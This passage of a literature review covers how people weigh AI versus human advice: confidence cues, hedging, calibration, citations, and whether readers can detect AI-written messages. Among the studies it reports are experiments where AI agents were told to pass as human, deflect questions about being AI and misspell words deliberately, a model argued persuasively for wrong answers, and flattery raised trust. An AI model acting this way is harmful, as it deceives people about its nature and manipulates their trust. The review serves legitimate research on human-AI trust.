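Two reviews of the wider literature also find that AI advice fares better in people's opinions than in their decisions. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between AI and human advice. People who had to decide whether to follow the advice generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt remote from their own lives. *AI aversion or appreciation?*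 (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. High satisfaction scores for a channel's agent may therefore overstate how much its answers change what employees do.

Whether people prefer human or AI advice also depends on how researchers ask. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. Among participants who had seen no advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI such as ChatGPT. Among those who read accurately labeled advice from the columnist and GPT-4, 53.2% preferred the columnist's.

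Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing how good the AI's advice was. That is plausible, but the two groups also answered different questions. The first said whom they would like to ask, and the second said which of two texts was more useful. An employee who would never choose to consult an agent might still find its answer useful when it appears in the thread.

### Errors, expertise and the type of task

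People don't always turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make errors. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that the usual finding, that people do turn away, comes from tasks in which they forecast from a set of cues, such as an applicant's test scores and work experience. Studies in which people forecast the next values in a series found the opposite. The first group of studies also tended to ask people to choose a forecaster, while the second tended to measure how far they took advice. People might refuse to hand a whole series of decisions to an algorithm that has made mistakes, yet still move some way toward its next recommendation.

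Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, observed this kind of partial adjustment. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial advisor's judgment and stated confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct one. Over hundreds of rounds with seven advisors, they adjusted their reliance to each advisor's characteristics and generally became more accurate as a result. But they still put too much weight on their own judgment, especially with the better advisors, and did so even when the researchers told them how accurate they and the advisor were. The experiment had no human advisors, so it can't show whether people would have treated a person differently.

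Publishing an agent's success rate may increase people's reliance on it less than its developers hope. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla told some participants that their advisor had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This made people rely more on human advisors, but the increase was smaller for algorithms, particularly in reporting decisions, where people feel more pressure to justify their judgment to an evaluator. An engineer who has to explain a change to a manager may feel similar pressure.

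Expertise has a clearer effect, but it applies to advice from people as well as algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice described as an algorithm's than to advice described as coming from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice was described as an algorithm's, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. The professionals were also older and nearly all men, so expertise may not account for the whole difference.

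If the same holds at work, senior engineers will often disregard an agent's answer, even when it is right. Newer colleagues will be more inclined to follow it, and they are least able to notice when it is wrong.

People may also take more care over AI advice. In two experiments reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a person. In the second experiment, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. Using a model of the decision process, the researchers attribute the delay to caution, meaning that participants needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. Participants in such experiments have little else to do, but an employee reading a channel between other tasks may not take the extra time.

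The broadest evidence concerns the type of task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* proposes that people favour AI when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. Across the studies it covers, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. According to a summary by the business school MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each study's context on the two conditions, so the result is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways. By this account, people would favour an agent's advice on a software fault and a person's advice on how to handle a colleague's complaint.

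This explanation doesn't fit the dating experiment well. Guessing whom a particular person will find attractive seems to call for a personal approach, yet participants gave more weight to the algorithm, perhaps because the human advice came from a group of 48 strangers who knew no more about that person than the participants did.

The type of task may also affect people's stated preferences more than their behavior. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how persuasive they found the advice. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own first forecast and how confident the advisor was compared with them. If employees behave the same way, how confident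 an agent sounds could affect them more than any preference for hearing from a colleague.

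## Which signs of confidence make people follow an answer?

Someone reading an answer in a channel usually can't see how often its author has been right, but can see how sure the author sounds. A confidence cue is anything in a message that signals how sure the author is, such as a stated probability, a hedge, or a fluent and detailed style. It is often sensible to treat these cues as evidence of accuracy, because people who sound surer tend to be right more often, though the relationship can be weak. The cues mislead readers when an author sounds equally sure of right and wrong answers.

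### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) named the tendency to favor confident advisors the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who had estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One advisor's probabilities were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. In the third experiment, the advisors' confidence also affected how many correct judgments the students thought each had made.

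Those students only evaluated the advisors, but *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) also measured how much people followed the advice. Its second study was a judge-advisor experiment in which 377 participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs. Some advisors were highly confident and others were not, and within each group some were always right and some always wrong. When participants never learned the correct answers, they gave confident advisors' estimates a weight of 0.93 and unconfident advisors' a weight of 0.60, and the advisors' accuracy made no difference to how much participants relied on them.

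Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. Another group could give up a ticket in a prize draw to find out how accurate the advisor's next estimate was. Only 35% of those with a confident advisor did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among participants who never checked, confident advisors had about twice the influence of unconfident ones (0.83 compared with 0.42). Among those who did check, confidence made no difference to influence, although people who choose to check may differ in other ways from people who don't.

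In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) report that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain.

### When a confident advisor turns out to be wrong

In Sah and colleagues' first study, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each of five photographs. They later rated their advisor's credibility from 1 to 5.

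| Advisor | Always right on the five photographs | Always wrong on the five photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (95% sure on average) | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident (30% sure on average) | 3.67 | 2.84 |

How far participants followed the advice depended on the advisor's accuracy, and confidence had no reliable effect on it. Confidence did affect advisors' reputations, helping accurate advisors and hurting inaccurate ones. Over the five photographs, participants gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.85 and inaccurate ones 0.50. The second figure is high for advisors who were wrong every time, but the researchers had told participants that the advisor had seen a full-length picture.

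People respond to a language model's errors in much the same way. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 undergraduates answer difficult science and logic questions, then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The instructions called the model "an advisor" and warned that it might be wrong. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant. Its answer was adopted by 95% of participants if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and by 61% if it had been wrong in all four. Participants were so unsure of their own answers to this question that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance.

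Without feedback, this learning disappeared. When a model was always wrong, participants adopted its answers 48% of the time, compared with 38% when a model was always right.

An engineer who runs a command that an agent posted in a channel may find out within a minute that it doesn't work. Colleagues who read the same answer will find out only if the engineer posts the result. When an agent interprets a company policy, people may never learn whether it was correct.

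### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, and 70 are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and readers who believe it will expect 10 errors and get 30. If a mistake wastes an hour and a check takes ten minutes, these readers would skip the check because they expect to lose an average of only 6 minutes per unchecked answer. The actual average is 18 minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

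Researchers often summarise calibration by grouping answers by confidence, measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. If the same agent gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is zero. Averaging this with the 20-point gap in the other group gives 10 points.

A probability can be well calibrated without being useful. An agent that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its readers can't tell which answers to check. For that they need discrimination, meaning higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

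Language models' statements about their own confidence have been a poor guide to the quality of their answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, however good their explanations were. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones. The models were less confident in answers that came from a user than in their own. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the problem to components inside the models that raise stated confidence once a model has settled on an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct.

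A language model's internal probabilities can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the explanation it writes. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). The estimates had discrimination scores, which measure how well right answers are separated from wrong ones, of 0.75 to 0.78. People who judged the answers after reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

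### Stated probabilities

A single confidence score has not reliably helped readers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a bar showing the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer.

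The bar made no statistically reliable difference to how often participants agreed with the AI or to how often they were right. Agreement with right answers was 77% with the bar and 82% without it, and agreement with wrong answers was 56% with the bar and 47% without it. Both results were worse with the bar, but the differences may well be due to chance. Participants who saw the bar were less confident in their own final answers.

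A third group saw each word shaded according to the probability the model had given it. This group agreed with the AI more often than the group with no uncertainty information, both when the AI was right (88%) and when it was wrong (58%), and was no more accurate overall. One possible reason is that a word can get a low probability simply because a synonym would also fit, while every word of a false statement can get a high one. Readers may have taken unshaded words as a sign that the claim was true.

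Highlighting an AI's confidence, whether high or low, can also make people less willing to trust and share its answers. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found this effect in an experiment with a large sample representative of the US population.

A model's self-reported probability is therefore not worth posting in a channel unless someone has compared it with the agent's record on similar questions. A score based on the model's internal probabilities is a better choice, but it would need the same comparison, and the experiment with shaded words shows that its presentation matters.

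### Hedges in words

People respond strongly to hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

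Judging whether hedges help requires knowing how they affect reliance on both right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. Two groups saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
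|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Half hedged impersonally ("It's unclear, but…") | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Hedging in the first person reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance overall. It didn't eliminate over-reliance, since people who saw no AI answers still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

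The result is surprising because the hedges were added at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. Extra checking by participants may explain it. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers hedged in the first person and 23% of the unhedged ones, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. The same hedge would probably help a channel reader less if they had no time to search.

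The overall figures also combine cases where hedging improved accuracy with cases where it reduced it. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, an impersonal hedge reduced participants' accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong. If a mistake matters equally in either case, a hedge with these effects helps only when the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. For first-person hedges, the loss was 4 points, the gain was 8 points and the threshold is about 69%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, but they suggest that an agent that is right nine times in ten would make its readers less accurate by hedging at random.

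Hedges work much better when they appear on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added hedges only to the AI contributions to a shared task that they knew were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones, which had no hedges, barely changed (79% to 74%, not a reliable difference). No deployed agent can place its hedges this accurately. When the hedges depended on the system's own measure of uncertainty, some appeared on right contributions, and people rated those contributions as less likely to be correct.

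Steyvers and colleagues also found that accurate hedges helped people judge which answers were likely to be right. They had models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability. But people's own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, whereas an employee in a channel can ask a colleague.

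In everyday use, hedges seem to prompt few visible checks. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from public or voluntarily shared conversations with chatbots. The odds that a user asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than moving on, were about 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty. This is only a correlation, and the transcripts don't record whether users checked elsewhere.

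### Length, detail and fluency

Longer answers seem more reliable even when they aren't. In a study with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of AI answers as well as their hedging. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, the bare answer, used about nine words to give only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the bare answers. But the extra detail didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score, which measures how well they did this, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers.

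This measured people's confidence in the answers, not whether they followed them. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded behaviour when they showed a fourth group a more elaborate display, which broke the AI's answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. This group clicked on links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with no uncertainty information. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often and were about equally accurate. Participants seem to have used the display in place of checking the answers, even though the answers still needed checking.

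Fluency is difficult to test separately, because making a text less fluent often removes information or introduces obvious mistakes. Jones and colleagues come closest in a later experiment that compared live conversations with a bare statement of the model's answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, but they also differed in detail and responsiveness. In their first experiment, participants' average confidence in their answer to the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The model argued for the wrong answer about half the time and was no less persuasive when it did.

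At work, a language model can produce fluent prose in seconds, so an employee can post a polished draft that nobody has checked.

### Citations

Unlike the other cues, a citation gives readers a way to check the answer, though most don't use it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links from other people's questions.

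People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and just holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Li and Aral likewise found that links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

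Both of these results concern trust, but the evidence on reliance is more encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the paper adds that junk sources or broken links would presumably not have this effect. Inconsistencies within an explanation also signaled that an answer might be unreliable.

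The findings are compatible if a few readers open the sources and correct their answers while many others are reassured just by seeing them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants described doing something in between, assuming an answer was right if a link's title matched it. This works badly when an agent cites outdated notes, because the title will still match.

An answer can also sound well sourced without giving the reader a link to check. Biswas and Lin's software detected references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the chatbot answers they analysed for this, and a web address in 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because in a small check only about two-thirds of the detected references were actually appeals to authority. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were exported, which would make the second figure too low. After correcting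 for false detections, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

### How a chat message differs

Participants in these experiments saw one answer and had a reason to judge it. In the two medical studies, half the AI's answers were wrong, which would make most people wary. Readers of a workplace agent that is usually right get far less practice at noticing errors, so they may pay less attention to its hedges than the participants did.

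Steyvers and colleagues found that even short explanations of 24 to 34 words, about the length of many channel posts, inspired more confidence than a bare answer. Hedges make a message longer, and a colleague who summarises an agent's answer for someone else may drop "I'm not sure, but" and keep the instruction.

Earlier replies can also act as confidence cues. Two colleagues may have added a thumbs-up before an employee reads an agent's answer. If one of them tried the fix and is reporting that it worked, later readers get some of the feedback that helped people recognise a bad advisor in experiments by Sah and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues. If they only meant to say thanks, the answer looks better supported than it is, and the reader may be unable to tell which they meant.

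## Can people tell when AI wrote a message?

Some posts in a channel aren't labeled as AI-written, such as those an agent sends through an employee's account or a colleague pastes from a chatbot, so readers can only guess from the text. In most experiments, people have guessed little better than chance, although a few experienced AI users have done very well on long articles.

### Hidden AI teammates

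*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a team chat. In it, 786 people worked in groups of three, many of which included one or two AI agents. Each group spent ten minutes in a text chat, either ranking items for surviving a plane crash in winter, debating whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing a film plot. Everyone had a neutral name, such as Kevin or Stuart. Participants thought their teammates were other participants, and nobody warned them about AI. Afterwards, they labeled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

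| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) | 685 |
| Human | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) | 887 |

The researchers had instructed the agents to pass as human by writing casual messages of no more than 20 words, making small spelling mistakes, and deflecting if anyone asked whether they were an AI. The agents also posted at irregular intervals. An ordinary workplace agent has no such instructions and would probably be easier to spot.

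### How signal detection works

The share of correct answers is a misleading measure here. Excluding "not sure" answers, participants were right 54% of the time, but someone who called every teammate human would have been right 56% of the time.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell AI from human, called sensitivity, from their general readiness to say "AI". It compares the hit rate, the share of AI teammates called AI (31.7%), with the false-alarm rate, the share of human teammates called AI (27.6%). A suspicious person will score high on both, so sensitivity depends on how far the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate.

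The theory treats each teammate as giving an impression of being more or less artificial. These impressions vary, and the theory assumes that they follow one normal distribution for humans and another, with the same spread, for AIs. The judge says "AI" when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations:

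d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. These participants' sensitivity was −0.477 − (−0.594) = 0.117. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity, judging equal numbers of humans and AIs, would be right 52% of the time. The same judge would be right 69% of the time with a sensitivity of 1 and 84% with a sensitivity of 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have had no ability to tell humans from AIs, and even the top of the range corresponds to only 55%.

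Yan and colleagues say they excluded "not sure" answers from the two rates, but their percentages are shares of all 685 and 887 judgments, so a "not sure" counts as not saying "AI". Excluding those answers makes little difference, with rates of 37.7% and 33.1% and sensitivity still about 0.12.

Of the teammates that participants called AI, 47% were AI, compared with 42% of those they called human. A participant's opinion was therefore almost useless for telling whether a teammate was AI.

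Participants who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were not reliably better at detecting AI. But each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to measure one person's ability, so the experiment could easily have missed a few people who detect AI well.

### Speed, style and scripted replies

Participants also briefly explained each judgment. When they called a teammate AI, they often mentioned fast replies, or answers that seemed repetitive or scripted. The word "fast" was typical of these explanations whether the teammate was an AI or a person. Yan and colleagues then measured features of each teammate's messages. In groups of two humans and one AI, they compared how participants interpreted these features with what the features actually indicated.

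| Feature of the messages | How participants tended to read it | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Quick replies | AI | Nothing reliable |
| Conversational style | Human | AI |
| Positive tone | Neither | AI |
| Varied vocabulary | Neither | AI |
| Few function words, such as "the" and "of" | Neither | AI |

Conversational style misled participants about whether AI wrote a message, probably because the researchers had told the agents to be casual. All the measured features together explained very little of the participants' judgments.

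Using the same features, a statistical classifier identified the AI in 95% of 149 mixed groups, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. It did equally well without information about reply speed. But the classifier had learned from other groups' chats in which the AI was labeled, and those agents followed the same instructions. The participants had no examples to learn from. The messages therefore contained usable evidence, but a person might not be able to learn to use it, and the classifier might fail on an agent with different instructions.

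Trust depended more on how a teammate behaved than on whether it was human or AI. Some agents had instructions to be supportive and others to be contrarian. On a seven-point scale, participants gave supportive agents an average trust rating of 5.57 and contrarian ones 4.87, a gap of 0.70. The gap between human teammates (5.47) and AI teammates overall (5.22) was only 0.25. The ratings don't show whose suggestions people followed, but they suggest that an agent could gain trust in a channel by praising colleagues' ideas, whether or not its own answers are good.

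### Cues that go out of date

People relied on poor cues to spot AI writing before chatbots were common. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether AI had written personal profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback made much difference.

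Participants tended to agree with one another, which suggests that they shared the same mistaken ideas. They took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in human writing. They took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, although these were no more common in human profiles. Nonsense and repetition were valid signs of AI, and a simple rule based on those two would have been right 59% of the time. The researchers then selected AI profiles that matched people's expectations of human writing. Participants judged 66% of these to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

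Some of the valid cues no longer work on newer models. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), 3,824 people each read a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by an AI. Some had to identify the AI's answer and others the person's.

| AI that wrote the answer | Sensitivity when picking the AI's answer | Sensitivity when picking the person's answer |
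|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

These scores are higher than the team-chat score partly because the judges could compare two answers side by side, which people reading a channel usually can't do.

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges used length effectively to recognise them. Judges still treated length as a sign of AI with GPT-5, although its answers were not longer than people's. Dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors had become better clues, but people made little use of them. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks as a judge without training on labeled pairs, so the difficulty was partly due to the human readers. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and people may find text from later models even harder to recognise. A lack of typing errors is also an unreliable clue, because a single line of instructions can make an agent misspell words, as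 it did in the team chats.

### Experienced AI users

Regular practice with AI text may help more than general knowledge about AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Four people who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. Their sensitivity was roughly 0.1, as in the team chats, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used language models for writing correctly identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones, a sensitivity above 3. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles.

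The five participants looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. A two-sentence channel message has little room for any of these. The researchers recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer, so the results don't show how well a typical heavy user would do.

An expert's accuracy could also drop sharply from one model to another. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro. When the researchers told o1-pro to make its articles seem more human, this person caught none. The expert missed so many by relying too much on informality as a sign of a human author, the same mistake that people made about the casual AI teammates.

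Zhao and colleagues studied more people and found a smaller benefit from experience. Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, and they relied on punctuation and typing errors rather than length. They were no better when asked to pick the person's answer. Software engineers who work with agents every day may therefore recognise a long, unedited AI answer fairly often, but there is no good evidence that they could recognise a short one.

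### Colleagues who know each other's style

The people in all these experiments were judging messages from strangers. A colleague can compare a post with years of earlier posts from its supposed author, and may know that this person never uses bullet points or has never worked on the system it discusses.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested how much knowing a person helps in spotting an AI imitation of them. They built an AI system to imitate one of the researchers, using 434,085 messages from his chats, a personality test and a short autobiography. In each of 20 rounds, a friend or colleague chatted with the researcher and the system at the same time and tried to say which was which. The friends and colleagues chose correctly in 13 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to distinguish guessing from fairly good detection.

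Human imitators were also hard to catch. When one friend imitated another, a third friend identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. Those who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average. Players looked for habits of spelling and vocabulary, personality traits such as a taste for jokes, and knowledge the person would have. The rules barred them from asking personal questions unrelated to the set topic, but a colleague in a channel can ask "did you run this yourself?"

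Other evidence suggests familiarity does help. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which imitations of a person failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. In a similar study summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the best predictors of whether a judge would catch an imitation were how often the judge and the imitated person texted each other and how much the judge had used AI before.

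These systems were meant to copy a particular person, but employees who paste a chatbot's answer usually don't try to make it sound like them, so the change of style may be obvious. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that two raters were fairly good at spotting AI-written answers to a survey, probably because the respondents made little effort to disguise them. Familiarity with a colleague's writing will help less in a team whose members run most of their posts through an AI, because there is little unassisted writing to compare with.

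Someone who correctly guesses whether AI worded a message still doesn't know whether anyone tested the advice, which matters more. An engineer may test a fix and then ask an AI to write it up, or may retype an untested AI answer in their own words. The tested fix is safer to follow, even though it looks more like AI wrote it.

### Suspicion of human authors

People who can't detect AI reliably will also mistake human authors for AI. In a study by Yan and colleagues, participants mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI, though they hadn't been warned that AI might be present. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, many people doubted that their advisor was human, even though the researchers had truthfully told them so and promised that the study involved no deception.

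When people write most of the posts in a channel, readers can wrongly suspect more posts of being AI-written than they correctly identify. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 100 posts. A reader with the hit and false-alarm rates from the team chats would suspect about 28 posts, including 22 written by people. A reader as good as the five experienced freelancers would suspect about 21, including 3 written by people.

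Readers may think less of a writer they suspect of using AI. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed 940 people press releases attributed to fictional freelancers and asked whether each was AI-generated. People had written all of them, but the researchers had reworded a few sentences in half of them to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". Participants judged 35% to 42% of the texts to be AI-generated, depending on the freelancer's apparent gender, race or nationality. They rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text and about 40 when they were sure an AI had.

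Suspicion may not have caused all of that drop. Participants who thought a text was poor may have both suspected AI use and declined to hire the writer, and the question itself invited suspicion. But the rewording made suspicion more common, so colleagues who naturally write in a formal or elaborate style may be suspected more often than others.

Participants also suspected male freelancers more often than female ones (42% compared with 35%), mainly when the text had the AI-like wording. They suspected freelancers with East Asian names and photos more often than white Americans by a similar margin, but this difference was not reliable once the researchers accounted for writing style. The researchers found no reliable difference between Black and white freelancers. In a real team, colleagues would know much more about an author than a name and a photo, and that knowledge could correct such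 suspicions or strengthen them.

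## What changes when the source is hidden or wrong?

Someone who sees an answer under a colleague's name will usually assume that the colleague wrote it. If an AI wrote it, that mistake could lead the reader to give the answer more weight, check it less, or blame the wrong party when it fails. Researchers have measured the effect on weight several times and the effect on checking in small studies of programmers. The evidence on blame is mostly about what people expect to happen.

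The cleanest way to measure the effect of an author's name is to show everyone the same text and vary only who readers think wrote it. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, which suggests that an AI's advice would have less influence if readers mistook the AI for a person. But the human advisors in those experiments were strangers, so experiments in which the supposed human author is an expert are a better guide to how readers treat a knowledgeable colleague.

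### Wrong advice under an expert's name

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was accurate in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some physicians saw them labeled as coming from an AI system and others saw them labeled as coming from an experienced radiologist.

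Wrong advice did about as much harm whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. The label made no statistically reliable difference to either group's diagnoses, although the margins of error allow for a moderate one. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but this scepticism did not reliably protect them from its errors. In total, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in every case where the advice was wrong.

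Like many people who ask a question in a channel, the physicians saw the advice before settling on an answer. But every physician received advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes alone.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports a similar result for advice that encouraged dishonesty. Participants reported the outcome of a die roll and could earn more by lying. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty reported 4.99 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who read advice encouraging honesty or no advice. Honest reports of a fair die would average 3.5. Human-written advice had much the same effect when the source was hidden, and telling participants who had written the advice made no reliable difference. The paper's explanation is that people gladly follow advice to do what they already want to do. An employee might welcome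 advice to take a risky shortcut for the same reason, but most technical questions involve less temptation.

The stated author of advice affects people's ratings somewhat more than their behaviour. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared three author labels. Participants rated advice labelled as a human's as more reliable and more empathic than advice labelled as an AI's, with both differences a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as an AI's.

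People may also think well of inaccurate answers when the source is hidden. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and used GPT-3, a now very old model, to generate other replies. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's replies. In one experiment, 96 people without medical expertise rated a selection of replies without knowing who had written them.

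| Reply | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI's, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI's, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy replies scored at least as well as the doctors' on all three measures, although the differences were not statistically reliable. The low-accuracy group included replies that the physicians were mostly unsure about as well as clearly wrong ones, which makes the result a little less alarming.

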